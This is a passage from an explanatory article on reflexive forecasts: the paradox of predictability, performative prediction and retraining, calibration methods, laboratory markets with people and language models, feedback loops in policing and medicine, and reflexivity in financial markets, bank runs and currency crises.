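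They explain the difference between embedded and external forecasts by counting equations. The laws and the initial state already fix the embedded forecast P and the action A. Requiring P = A adds a third equation in the same two unknowns, and the three may have no common solution. An external forecast adds its own unknown, so it can always match A. Scriven's claim that the information implies a false forecast or none is therefore mistaken. The information implies which light will come on, but the embedded predictor can't announce this without changing the outcome.

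Ismael denies that determinism implies a perfect predictor could exist inside the universe. The laws yield a definite future only from a complete list of the past events that could affect it, and no one inside the universe can have that list in time. If a burst of radiation sets out towards the box from one light-hour away, no signal can bring news of it before it arrives an hour later. But distant events can't be what defeats the predictor in practice. Dorst points out that someone could design a box whose response doesn't depend on fine details, and a predictor with slightly imperfect measurements would know exactly how such a box works.

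Ismael's second explanation accounts for this case. Every route from the predictor's information to the light passes through the forecast, so learning more about the past doesn't help. She adds that such interference is negligible when people predict the tides but very disruptive in social life.

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think the paradox can be explained without a theory of physics. Nobody can truthfully say, "I correctly predict that you will have eggs tomorrow, and because you heard me you won't." The sentence contradicts itself whether or not the universe is deterministic or the speaker all-knowing. Dorst concedes that the situation is logically impossible but still wants to know why an embedded predictor can't have the knowledge it would need. His answer is that laws of nature merely summarise everything that ever happens, including what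 the box will do, so no one can know them all beforehand. For forecasting, Garrett and Joaquin's simpler explanation is enough, because knowing more would not remove the contradiction.

The British brain scientist Donald MacKay, who wrote on the subject from the late 1950s, made an argument that applies even to people who aren't trying to prove a forecast wrong. Suppose a scientist examines a woman's brain and correctly predicts that she will order cake. If she heard the prediction and believed it, her brain would no longer be in the state the scientist examined. So she isn't obliged to believe the prediction before she decides, and MacKay called her choice logically indeterminate until then. The scientist might find another prediction that allows for the effect of believing it, but it would be correct only if she believed it. The wheat growers were in the same position, because the price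 was $6.25 only if they expected $6.25.

Rummens and Cuypers object that MacKay counts a prediction as true only if it would stay true whether or not the subject heard and believed it. By that standard, no statement about a future choice is true or false, which seems odd when the woman orders the cake, as the scientist privately predicted. MacKay was right that she has no obligation to believe the scientist, but that doesn't make the private prediction any less true.

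Alvin Goldman asked whether a person could read a complete and correct account of his own life. In a passage from Goldman's *Actions, Predictions, and Books of Life* (1968), which Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012) reprints, a man finds such a book and decides to refute one of its entries. He drifts off, notices that it is 3:21, and thinks he has already succeeded because he remembers the entry as being for 3:19. He leafs through the book to check and reads "He is reading this sentence" in the entry for 3:21, which is still the time on the clock.

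In a textbook version with a different ending, from Broadview Press' *Free Will* (2011), Fred reads the book's forecast of what colour socks he will wear before he gets dressed, then puts on another colour. The book can't forecast his choice correctly because he reads the forecast and defies it, but a psychologist who keeps the forecast from him can.

Both stories are consistent, because reading the entry leads Goldman's reader to fulfill it, while Fred would falsify any entry he read about his socks. If someone reads a correct book about his own future, every entry he reads must be a fixed point. Rummens and Cuypers call such a book a quirky exception without philosophical significance. They may be right that no such book will ever exist, but Goldman was only arguing that reading a correct account of one's own future is possible.

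The paradox is also used in arguments about free will. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, uses a person's ability to act against any revealed prediction to argue that this kind of freedom is compatible with determinism. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, denies that the paradox shows that determinism leaves room for such freedom. Rummens and Cuypers take a position in between and conjecture that people can accept or reject a forecast revealed to them. But they also point out that unpredictability is neither necessary nor sufficient for freedom. The box is unpredictable in the relevant sense but has no freedom, while a man who helps his neighbour repair a shed, as everyone expected, may be entirely free.

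### Forecasts stated as probabilities

A forecaster might try to avoid being proved wrong by giving a probability. Suppose an app publishes the probability each day that Ana will cycle to work, and she cycles if it is below 0.5 and takes the bus otherwise. The usual penalty is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if she cycles and 0 if she doesn't.

| Published probability that Ana cycles | What Ana does | Squared error |
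|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | cycles | 0.81 |
| 0.30 | cycles | 0.49 |
| 0.49 | cycles | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | takes the bus | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | takes the bus | 0.81 |

If the app publishes a number p below 0.5, the squared error is (1 − p)², which is more than 0.25. If it publishes 0.5 or more, the squared error is p², which is at least 0.25. So no published number scores better than 0.25, the same score as a 50 percent forecast for a fair coin. But unlike a coin toss, Ana's choice follows a rule. A friend who knows the rule and sees the app can forecast her choice with a squared error of zero, as long as she doesn't also react to the friend's forecast.

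Ana's reaction function jumps from 1 down to 0 when the forecast reaches 0.5, so it never meets the 45-degree line. Without such a jump, some forecast of a contrarian's behavior will come true. Scriven thought that contrarians could falsify percentages as easily as single forecasts, by doing something 100 − r percent of the time when told they will do it r percent of the time. This works for forecasts of 70 or 20 percent, but a forecast of 50 percent comes true because 100 − r is also 50. Some forecast had to come true because the reaction is continuous and bounded, as the 1954 theorem requires. The contrarian could falsify the 50 percent forecast too by doing the thing every time after hearing it.

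If Ana instead tossed a coin to decide whether to cycle whenever the app published 0.5, that forecast would be perfectly calibrated, but its squared error would still be 0.25. Under her original rule, she would cycle on half the days if the app alternated between 0.49 and 0.50. The forecasts would then look calibrated to anyone who rounded them to "about 50 percent", but they would be no more accurate than before.

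### How often people defy forecasts

Harel classifies self-defeating reactions by whether anyone could foresee them and whether the agent is trying to falsify the forecast.

| Reaction | Can the forecaster foresee it? | Is the agent trying to falsify the forecast? | Can a published forecast be right, in Harel's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Yes | No | In some cases |
| Strong | No | No | Never |
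| Vicious | Either | Yes | Never |

The wheat growers who respond to a forecast glut react weakly, the engineer who invents a defence against an asteroid reacts strongly, and contrarian agents react viciously. Harel uses a two-stage game to prove that published forecasts of contrarian agents always fail. A scientist publishes a forecast of some quantity, and then an agent who controls that quantity sees the forecast and chooses the value. The scientist scores a point if the two match, and the agent scores a point if they differ. The agent can always choose a different value and always does better by doing so.

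Grunberg and Modigliani had already compared the situation to a game of matching coins in which the forecaster must show a coin first. If both players showed their coins together, each could toss, and the forecaster would win half the time. When the forecaster shows first, the other player can always choose the opposite side, so the forecaster never wins.

The game assumes that the agent can set the outcome alone, which is rare outside small matters such as which socks to wear. Suppose one contrarian farmer can grow anything from nothing to 2 percent of a country's wheat, and everyone else's harvest is known. A forecast in the middle of the possible range will be wrong by at most 1 percent of the crop. The farmer can still make the forecast wrong, but few of its users would notice.

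Grunberg and Modigliani dismissed defiance of this kind because it "does not seem to be empirically important". Harel replies that people may accept a loss to defeat a forecast if they gain by discrediting the forecaster. He imagines a government economist who sets the price of wheat by predicting supply and demand. The growers think the price is too low, but the economist's forecasts keep coming true, so nobody listens to them. One season they deliberately grow less than the economist predicted, at some cost to themselves. The resulting shortage makes the price look too low, and the minister may raise it. Harel suggests that firms with market power do something similar under real price controls. Shortages often follow such controls, as they have in Hungary.

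He offers no confirmed case, and says verifying one would be difficult because firms would hide what they were doing. Shortages also have a more ordinary explanation, since firms have less reason to produce when the price is low. His growers also aren't fully contrarian. If the economist had predicted a shortage and raised the price, they would have got what they wanted and had no reason to prove the forecast wrong. They object to one forecast, whereas Ana and the box make any forecast they receive wrong.

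Scriven's definition of a contrarian suggests why full contrarians are uncommon. A contrarian must value surprising the forecaster more than the difference between the best and worst options. Someone choosing the colour of a pair of socks could easily meet this condition, but someone deciding whether to keep a job or take a medicine would have to care more about being unpredictable than about the job or their health.

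There is little direct evidence of people defying predictions about themselves. Rummens and Cuypers cite the psychologist Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance, which holds that people who feel their freedom is threatened try to reassert it. The theory makes defiance plausible, particularly when a forecast sounds like an order, but we can infer little from it about how often a mere forecast provokes defiance. The polling experiments found the opposite effect, with voters becoming more likely to vote for a party when told it was gaining.

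Defiance should be more common where one side can use a correct forecast against the other, as in poker, business or war, because people then have a practical reason to be unpredictable. But a poker player who has guessed that an opponent is bluffing has no reason to say so before calling the bet. Forecasts in such contests usually stay private, and they are hard to make because each side is also trying to guess what the other has guessed.

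## Learning to forecast people who keep reacting

An economist who doesn't know how wheat growers will react to a forecast can publish one, wait for the harvest and then correct it. The simplest rule is to publish last year's price as this year's forecast. For the growers with R(P) = 10 − 0.6P, the forecasts then go from $7 to $5.80, $6.52 and $6.09, just as the growers' own expectations did earlier. Each forecast is 0.6 times as far from the fixed point of $6.25 as the one before, so the forecasts approach it without the economist ever calculating it.

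Now suppose the growers react twice as strongly, so that R(P) = 13.75 − 1.2P. The fixed point is still $6.25, but a first forecast of $7 is followed by forecasts of $5.35, $7.33, $4.95 and $7.81, each 1.2 times as far from $6.25 as the one before. The swings keep widening until something stops them, such as growers running out of land.

Smaller corrections solve this problem. If the economist moves the forecast only halfway towards the latest price each time, a forecast of $7 is followed by forecasts of $6.18 and then $6.26. With these growers, the forecasts converge as long as the economist moves the forecast less than ten-elevenths of the way.

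Smaller corrections don't help when positive feedback is strong. Suppose each extra withdrawal that depositors expect causes more than one extra withdrawal. A forecast slightly above the fixed point then leads to an outcome further above it, so moving the forecast any part of the way towards the outcome moves it away from the fixed point. The forecasts keep rising until they reach another fixed point, which may be a full bank run.

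A forecaster can also learn faster by using earlier results as well as the latest one. A forecast of $7 led to $5.80, and a forecast of $5.80 led to $6.52. If the economist assumes that the reaction function is a straight line, she can use those two harvests to calculate a forecast of $6.25 for the third. Real harvests also vary with the weather, so she would need data from many more. A related result holds for machine-learning models. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one leads to a fixed point in a broader class of problems.

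### Retraining a model

Banks use models to predict which loan applicants will default and charge riskier applicants more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose 10 percent of a group of applicants would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises their interest rate enough to add half a point to their actual risk. If the bank predicts 10 percent, 15 percent default. If it retrains the model on those loans and predicts 15 percent, 17.5 percent default. Further retraining moves the prediction towards 20 percent, where it stays.

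In the 2020 paper that introduced the term performative prediction, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues asked when retraining settles down like this. They called a model performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that results from its own use. A bank that retrains a stable model gets the same model back. When the model is a single number and the penalty is squared error, as with the wheat price, the stable model is the fixed point.

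Their main theorem says that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. It uses three quantities:

- ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit.
- γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model for a given set of data.
- β measures how much a shift in the data changes the slope of the error.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

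The proof compares two models a distance d apart. The data they bring about differ by at most εd, and the best models for those two sets of data differ by at most (εβ/γ)d. When εβ/γ is below 1, every round of retraining brings the two models closer together, so retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. When the forecast is a single number and the loss is squared error, γ and β are equal, and the condition is that the outcome moves by less than the forecast does. The first group of wheat growers meets this condition, with a factor of 0.6, but the second, with a factor of 1.2, does not.

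The second group also shows how the 2020 theorem differs from the 1954 one, which guarantees only that a fixed point exists. The 2020 theorem also guarantees that retraining finds it, provided the reaction is weak. If the reaction jumps, there may be no fixed point. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome follows the same rule as Ana, who cycles only if an app's forecast is below one half. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever.

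A forecaster also has to decide how often to publish an update. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, publishing after every new observation works well when people react weakly. When they react strongly, collecting more data between updates is faster and requires fewer updates.

The basic theory assumes that people always react to the same model in the same way, however many models came before it. That is doubtful for wheat growers, who may stop believing an economist after a few bad forecasts. Every forecast before the last one is wrong to some extent, so publishing forecasts while still learning can reduce the trust that makes people react to them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention later work by Góis and colleagues that allows for this loss of trust.

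### Calibration whatever the reaction

Retraining can't reach a fixed point for Ana because none exists, but the app can still be calibrated in a slightly looser sense, even if we know nothing about her rule.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) describes the research on this as a response to Schervish, who showed in 1985 that no algorithm can guarantee calibration in the classical sense. Ana's rule suggests why, since no forecast between 0 and 1 matches how often she cycles after seeing it.

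In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can avoid this by choosing forecasts at random. If the app is about to publish either 0.49 or 0.51 and Ana has to decide before she sees which, she can no longer do the opposite of each forecast. The app can then adjust how likely it is to publish each number so that its errors cancel out over time, whatever she does.

Later methods work even if Ana sees the forecast first, as long as the test of calibration treats forecasts as close as 0.4999 and 0.5001 as related. In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (2021), Foster and Hart derive both kinds of result from one principle, which is to choose each forecast so that the expected track record can only improve. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), a tutorial on these methods, describes them as correcting past mistakes instead of looking into the future.

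Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, applied such a method to reflexive forecasts. The algorithm, called K29, comes from work that Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. For a yes-or-no event, it chooses each forecast as follows:

1. For every probability p from 0 to 1, add up the past errors, each being the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. Give more weight to errors from forecasts close to p. Call the total S(p). If it is positive, forecasts near p have been too low.
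2. If S(1) is zero or more, publish 1. Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or less, publish 0.
3. In all other cases S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it crosses zero somewhere between them. Publish the probability where it does.

If the weight on an error is 1 minus the distance between the two forecasts, the first eight forecasts for Ana are 1, 0, 0.50, 0.30, 0.53, 0.38, 0.53 and 0.41. She defies every one, but the forecasts gather around one half and she cycles about half the time.

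The method works because no outcome can add to an existing imbalance in the errors. In step 2, the new error can't have the same sign as the weighted total of past errors, since a forecast of 1 can be too high but never too low. In step 3, the past errors near the published forecast already cancel out. The weighted total therefore grows no faster than the square root of the number of forecasts, so the average error is at most 0.1 after 100 forecasts and 0.01 after 10,000.

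Like the 1954 proof, step 3 needs a continuous curve, one that can't get from one side of a line to the other without crossing it. But that curve is now S, which the forecaster draws up, and people can react in any way, including with sudden jumps. Perdomo points out that such jumps are common in practice. School counsellors, for example, often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed cutoff.

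If people do react continuously, calibration leads the forecaster to a fixed point. Someone who kept publishing prices near $7 to the first wheat growers would keep seeing prices near $5.80, and the errors would accumulate. A calibrated forecaster can keep using only forecasts that are close to the prices that follow them. This holds for the second group of growers too, so K29 avoids the widening swings that come from repeating last year's price. But when there are several fixed points, K29 can settle on a bad one.

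Perdomo also turned the method into a permanent forecaster. It keeps every rule it used during a trial period and picks one at random for each new case. He proved that this forecaster is calibrated and, for yes-or-no outcomes, performatively stable, with errors that shrink as fast as they would if nobody reacted. The proof assumes that forecasts influence outcomes but not the information the forecaster starts from, so it doesn't cover loan applicants who rearrange their finances to look safer.

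He then gave an example in which this guarantee is worth little. An event's true probability is 0.01 higher than any forecast up to one half and 0.01 lower than any forecast above one half, so no single forecast is correct. If the forecaster publishes 0.500 half the time and 0.501 the other half, the event's probability is 0.510 after the first forecast and 0.491 after the second. The average forecast and the average probability are both 0.5005, so anyone who treats the two forecasts as nearly the same will find them calibrated. But their average squared error is about 0.25, the same as forecasting 0.5 for a fair coin toss.

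If the forecaster always published 0 instead, the event would happen 1 percent of the time, and the squared error would be 0.01. Publishing 1 does equally well, since the event then happens 99 percent of the time. These forecasts are slightly miscalibrated but far more accurate, because they make the event easy to predict. The forecaster is steering the outcome, and whether that is an improvement depends on the event.

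*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* makes the related criticism that backward-looking methods often just converge to the base rate, which is how often the event happens overall. A weather service could be calibrated by forecasting a 30 percent chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 30 percent of days, but the forecast wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. K29 can do better if it also compares cases by their known features, such as air pressure, so the criticism applies mainly to its simplest versions.

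### People and language models in laboratory markets

Economists have studied this kind of learning in experiments where the participants are both the forecasters and the people who react. The participants forecast a price, and their average forecast determines it. In a 2009 experiment by Heemeijer and colleagues, groups of six people forecast prices for 50 rounds. They could see past prices but not each other's forecasts, and the experimenters paid them for accuracy. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) describes the experiment in detail.

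In the market with positive feedback, the price was 20/21 times the sum of the average forecast and 3. In the market with negative feedback, it was 20/21 times the difference between 123 and the average forecast. The experimenters added a little random noise to both prices. Both markets have a fixed point of 60, and in both the price moves by about 95 cents for each dollar the average forecast moves. If everyone had forecast the last price, the gap between the price and 60 would have shrunk by about 5 percent each round in both markets.

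In the experiment, prices typically reached 60 within ten rounds with negative feedback. With positive feedback, they swung widely, and some groups' prices had still not settled by the end.

The payment rule helps explain the difference. A perfect forecast earned 1,300 points, and a forecast that missed by 7 or more earned nothing. If everyone forecasts 80 with positive feedback, the price is about 79, and each person earns about 1,276 points. With negative feedback, the same forecasts lead to a price of about 41, and everyone earns nothing. A group with positive feedback can therefore be very accurate at almost any price, so its members learn little from their errors about where the fixed point is. They also have a reason to follow trends, because a rise continues if the others expect it to. On average, participants with positive feedback added about two-thirds of the latest price change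 to their forecasts, while those with negative feedback ignored trends.

Bubbles were much larger in a 2008 experiment by Cars Hommes and colleagues, in which today's price depended on forecasts of tomorrow's. The asset paid an average dividend of 3 a round and the interest rate was 5 percent, so the asset was worth 60. Five of the six human groups produced a bubble, which *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) defines as a price that stays above 300 for at least three rounds. Peak prices averaged about 790 across all six groups. Bubbles took about 16 rounds to build, and the price halved within about three rounds of the peak.

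In this market too, the price moves by less than the average forecast does, which is the condition for retraining to converge. The price would have converged if people had only repeated past prices, but they extrapolated growth. The 2020 theorem covers a forecaster who fits a model to the latest data as if those data won't change. Whether a group settles on a fixed point depends on how its members learn as well as on how strongly the outcome responds to their forecasts.

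Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ran the 2009 experiment again with six copies of a language model in place of the six people.

| Forecasters | Negative feedback | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Usually settled at 60 within 10 rounds | Large swings, and only some groups settled |
| GPT-3.5 | Settled after about 25 rounds | Large, slower swings without settling |
| GPT-4 | Settled after 10 to 15 rounds | Settled quickly, slightly above 60 |

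These results are for models that could see their own reasoning from the previous three rounds. GPT-4 failed to settle in either market when it could see only one round of its earlier reasoning. The models also varied less from one another than people do. In one GPT-3.5 bubble, the price stopped rising when one of the six copies lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though it wrote that the price would keep rising. The paper attributes this to randomness in the model's output, so chance may have ended the bubble.

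Saxena and colleagues repeated the 2008 experiment with 15 newer models, again using six copies of one model in each market. Four models formed a bubble in every run, and a fifth, Qwen3-32B, did so in 40 percent of runs. Seven formed no bubbles but made biased forecasts or let prices drift. Only GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very near 60. The researchers suggest that bubbles come from models of middling ability, which can extrapolate a trend but cannot work out what the asset is worth. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles only when it could reason before answering.

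Mixed markets were harder to predict. Only two of the six models formed bubbles on their own, but together the six produced a bubble in 26 of 50 runs. In six of those runs, most of the turbulence came after a fairly calm first half. The runs differed only in the random numbers behind the models' answers. An outside forecaster who knew all six models well could have given little better than even odds of a bubble.

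Better forecasters did not always calm the market. When Saxena and colleagues placed one copy of Gemini 3 Flash among five copies of Qwen3-14B, Gemini started by forecasting 60, then worked out how the others were forecasting and joined the trend. It earned about 536 points a round, while the others earned 388, and bubbles formed and burst faster than without it. GPT-5 Mini also abandoned 60, but it blended the trend with more cautious estimates. It earned about 320 points, and the bubbles in its market took longer to build. Forecasting 60 is correct when everyone else does it too, but it loses many points when they don't.

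Some models had probably been trained on descriptions of the original experiment. When asked, o3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 could identify it, so those that stayed near 60 may not have worked out the asset's value independently. But o3 formed a bubble every time even though it could identify the experiment. None of the models could report how high the human bubbles had risen.

### Forecasts that confirm themselves in the data

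In the laboratory, everyone eventually sees the true price, but outside it a forecast can also affect which outcomes anyone records. Police forecasts of where crime will happen, for example, influence where officers patrol. Perdomo and colleagues note that the patrols may deter crime, which would make such a forecast self-defeating. But patrols also discover crimes that nobody would otherwise have recorded, which can make a wrong forecast look right.

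Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but by chance the police recorded 60 crimes in the first last year and 40 in the second. They forecast the same numbers for this year and send 60 patrols to the first district and 40 to the second. If each patrol records one crime, the new figures are again 60 and 40. The forecast matches the records every year, and the police never find out that the districts have equal crime. If they sent every patrol to the district with the higher forecast, the other district's recorded crime would fall to zero.

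Hardt and Mendler-Dünne call such cases data feedback loops, in which a model's output enters the data used to train later models. They cite Ensign and colleagues (2018), among others, on the unfairness this can cause. In the example, the police could escape the loop by counting crimes per patrol, which would be equal in the two districts. That works only if they keep sending some patrols to both. As Fybish and Susnjak (2025) point out in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, lenders have a similar problem because they learn who repays only among the applicants they approved.

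The most serious cases are in medicine. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that predict whether a patient will die. If the predicted risk is high, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment and offer only supportive care, and the patient then dies. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 60 percent risk of death and another 100 a 10 percent risk, and these predictions would be exactly right if doctors treated everyone. Because of the predictions, doctors withdraw treatment from the first group, and 95 of those patients die.

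Doctors often judge such a model by how well it ranks patients. One common measure is how often the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, counting ties as half. With everyone treated, this model would have scored 0.77. After doctors started acting on its predictions, it scored 0.93, even though 35 more patients died.

A calibration check would reveal the error, because the model predicted that 60 percent would die and 95 percent did. But the usual response to poor calibration is to retrain. The new model gives the first group a 95 percent risk, doctors withdraw treatment as before, and 95 percent die. The model is now calibrated, stable and excellent at ranking patients, and nothing in the hospital's records suggests that 35 of those who died could have lived. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the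 data these models bring about never contradict them. Similarly, the records of the bank whose predictions settled at 20 percent couldn't show that the same applicants would have defaulted half as often at the lowest interest rate.

The opposite can happen when a forecast helps people. Fybish and Susnjak's other main example is a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, so that staff can follow up with them. Suppose it gives a group of patients a 40 percent risk, nurses phone them regularly, and only 15 percent come back. The model now looks wrong because the calls it prompted kept patients out of hospital. If the hospital retrains it on these patients, the predicted risk drops to 15 percent, the nurses stop phoning, and 40 percent come back. Further retraining would repeat the cycle, like the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0.

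The error comes from treating the outcome under one decision as a fact about the patient. A model could instead predict what would happen with treatment and without it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) suggests the same approach for loans, with a separate prediction of default for each interest rate, but warns that applicants may still change their finances to get a better score. Such predictions need data on both choices, and the hospital stops collecting those data once doctors withdraw treatment from every high-risk patient. The hospital could collect them again by hiding the model's score from doctors for some randomly chosen patients, then compare how many die in each group.

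## Reflexivity in financial markets

In a financial market, the price works as a public forecast. Investors who pay $50 for a share expect the company's future earnings to justify that price. The company and its lenders also base decisions on the price, and if those decisions change the company's earnings, the price is a reflexive forecast. Most economists think traders' reactions keep prices near a fixed point, but the investor George Soros thinks those reactions often drive prices away from one.

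### Soros on booms and busts

Soros set out his theory of reflexivity in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (Soros, 2014) restates it and traces it to his student years, when Karl Popper was his tutor. In this theory, people in a market try both to understand the market and to profit from it. Their understanding is always partly wrong, and when they trade on a wrong view, they change the prices the view is about. Sometimes they also change the underlying businesses, so the facts no longer provide an independent check on the view.

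Soros gives the example of companies that raise their earnings per share by issuing new shares at inflated prices. Suppose a company with 1 million shares earns $1 million a year, and investors pay $30 a share because they expect its earnings to grow. The company issues 100,000 new shares, raises $3 million and buys a slow-growing firm that earns $300,000 a year. Earnings per share rise from $1 to $1.18, so investors see the growth they expected, although neither business has improved. If its shares had sold for $10, the company would have had to issue 300,000, and earnings per share would have stayed at $1. To keep growing this way, it must make larger purchases each year, and when it can't, the growth stops.

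According to Soros, every bubble combines a real trend with a misconception about it. In a property boom, the trend is easy credit, and the misconception is that the value of property doesn't depend on how easily people can borrow. Cheap loans raise property prices, and higher prices make existing loans look safer, so lenders relax their standards and lend more. If the boom survives a setback, it grows stronger. Eventually expectations rise higher than reality can support, but many people keep buying for a while after they begin to have doubts. When prices turn, they fall faster than they rose, because lenders force borrowers to sell.

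Soros calls feedback negative if it brings beliefs and reality closer together and positive if it drives them apart. By his definition, the wheat growers whose price swings kept widening are an example of positive feedback, even though a higher forecast lowers their price.

The theory is hard to test. Soros says negative feedback can end a boom at any stage, but he does not predict when a boom will turn, so a boom that collapses early and one that lasts another ten years both fit the theory. He concedes that his theory and the mainstream one are both "pseudo-scientific" by Popper's standards, and offers his investment record as evidence instead. The record suggests he can spot mispriced assets, but his skill may not depend on the theory. His public forecasts have been less reliable. In *The Crisis of Global Capitalism* (1998), he predicted the imminent breakdown of the global financial system,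 and he later admitted he was wrong.

In *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory*, Frydman and Goldberg (2013) try to incorporate Soros's idea into mathematical models that economists can still test against data. In *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy*, Patomäki argues that economists generally lack decisive tests for choosing between theories, so this objection to Soros's theory also applies to some extent to its rivals.

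### Rational expectations

Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, proposed that firms' expectations are, on average, the same as the forecasts of the correct economic theory. He argued that if the theory forecast wheat prices better than growers did, someone who knew the theory could profit by storing wheat, running a farm or selling forecasts. Those opportunities disappear only when the growers' average expectation matches the theory's forecast.

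If the wheat growers whose price swings kept widening all expected $7, the price would be $5.35, and anyone who worked this out could profit from the others' mistake. Only an expectation of $6.25, the fixed point, leaves no such opportunity. Muth's growers therefore reach the fixed point without an economist announcing it. Muth concluded that a public prediction of the kind Grunberg and Modigliani had studied would have no substantial effect unless it contained inside information.

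Muth cited surveys in which the average expectation in an industry was as accurate as elaborate systems of equations, although individual firms disagreed widely. Firms' errors have little effect on the price as long as they are not strongly correlated. Soros thinks investors' errors often are correlated, and this is the main point on which the two theories differ. Neither theory is right about every market. In the laboratory markets with positive feedback, participants made the same errors because they followed the same trend, whereas with negative feedback the price soon settled.

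Muth's idea implies that public forecasts of share price changes are self-defeating. If a credible analyst says that a $50 share will cost $60 next month, buyers bid it up to nearly $60 today, and the predicted rise doesn't happen next month. Econlib's entry on rational expectations explains how this reasoning leads to the efficient-markets theory, which holds that price changes, after adjustments for dividends and discounting, are unpredictable because investors have already used every pattern they could find.

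### Bank runs and currency crises

Under rational expectations, people's forecasts are at a fixed point, but there may be more than one. The standard example is Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's 1983 model of bank runs. Suppose 100 people each deposit $100. The bank invests the money in projects that double it in two years but return only the original sum if sold after one. It promises $128 to anyone who withdraws after a year.

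If only the 25 depositors who need cash withdraw, each of the others gets about $181 at the end of the second year. But if 57 or more withdraw, those who wait get less than the $128 paid for withdrawing early, so everyone is better off withdrawing. The bank then runs out of money after paying 78 people. Forecasts of 25 and 100 withdrawals are both fixed points. In Merton's story the run starts with a false rumour, but here depositors can know that the bank is sound and still be right to run if they expect the others to.

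Diamond and Dybvig also showed how to remove the bad fixed point. If the bank announces that it will stop paying after 25 withdrawals, depositors who can wait have no reason to hurry. Deposit insurance has the same effect, and it also works when nobody knows in advance how many people will need cash.

In papers from 1986 and 1996, the economist Maurice Obstfeld showed that currency crises can be self-fulfilling in a similar way when a government fixes its exchange rate. The government defends the rate by buying its own currency with foreign reserves. Suppose two traders each hold 6 units of the currency, selling costs a trader 1 unit, and the currency loses half its value if the reserves run out.

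- With reserves of 20, the traders can't exhaust them even together, so neither sells.
- With reserves of 6, either trader can exhaust them alone, so both sell.
- With reserves of 10, a trader who sells alone loses 1, but if both sell, each gains 1.5. Each trader should therefore sell if the other does and hold if the other holds.

With reserves of 10, a crisis can start without any bad news about the economy. A forecaster who knows everything about the reserves and the traders' finances still can't tell whether a crisis will happen.

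Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin (1998) showed that this uncertainty can disappear when people know slightly less. Suppose a government gives up its fixed exchange rate if the share of speculators who attack the currency exceeds the government's strength. An attack costs a speculator 40 cents and pays a dollar if it succeeds. If everyone knows that the strength is exactly 0.5, there are two fixed points, one where everyone attacks and one where nobody does.

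Now suppose each speculator has only a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the strength. Someone whose estimate is clearly below zero attacks whatever the others do, because the government would give up even if nobody attacked. Someone with a slightly higher estimate expects many others to be in that position and so attacks too, and the same reasoning extends to still higher estimates. In the other direction, speculators who estimate a strength above 1 stay out, and so do those with slightly lower estimates.

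The two chains of reasoning meet at 0.6. A speculator with that estimate does not know how it ranks among the others, so the share who attack is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. There is a 40 percent chance that the share exceeds 60 percent, which makes the expected gain from attacking equal to the cost. If the estimates are accurate enough, the government therefore gives up when its strength is below 0.6 and holds out when it is above, so a forecaster who knows its strength can predict the outcome.

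This result depends on the information being private. George-Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning showed in 2006 that there can again be several fixed points if speculators also see a precise public signal, such as a market price that combines their estimates. A published forecast is also a public signal. An accurate public estimate of a government's strength could make a crisis harder to predict, because each speculator would know what the others had read.

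In practice, the difference between public and private information may be modest. Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested the theory in a 2004 laboratory experiment, giving some groups public information and others private estimates. Both kinds of group attacked only when conditions passed a threshold, and their thresholds were about equally predictable.

### Trading signals that weaken after publication

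Academic research on share prices provides a large natural test of self-defeating forecasts. Since the 1970s, finance journals have published hundreds of signals, such as recent price rises or high profitability, that seem to predict which shares will outperform. Anyone who reads about a signal can trade on it, which should reduce the profit it offers.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 signals from 80 papers. For each one, they ranked shares by the signal, then simulated buying the fifth with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest. They compared the strategy's returns during the years the original paper studied, between the end of its data and its publication, and after publication.

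Returns averaged 0.58 percent a month in the original data. They were 26 percent lower than that between the end of the data and publication, and 58 percent lower after publication. The first decline can't come from readers of the published article. It reflects the original researchers' luck or their searching until they found a pattern, although some traders may have read early drafts. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to people trading on the publication.

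They also found signs of that trading. After publication, more people traded the affected shares and bet against the ones that the signals disfavoured. Returns from the signals stayed higher where trading was costly or risky, because traders stop when the profit no longer covers the cost.

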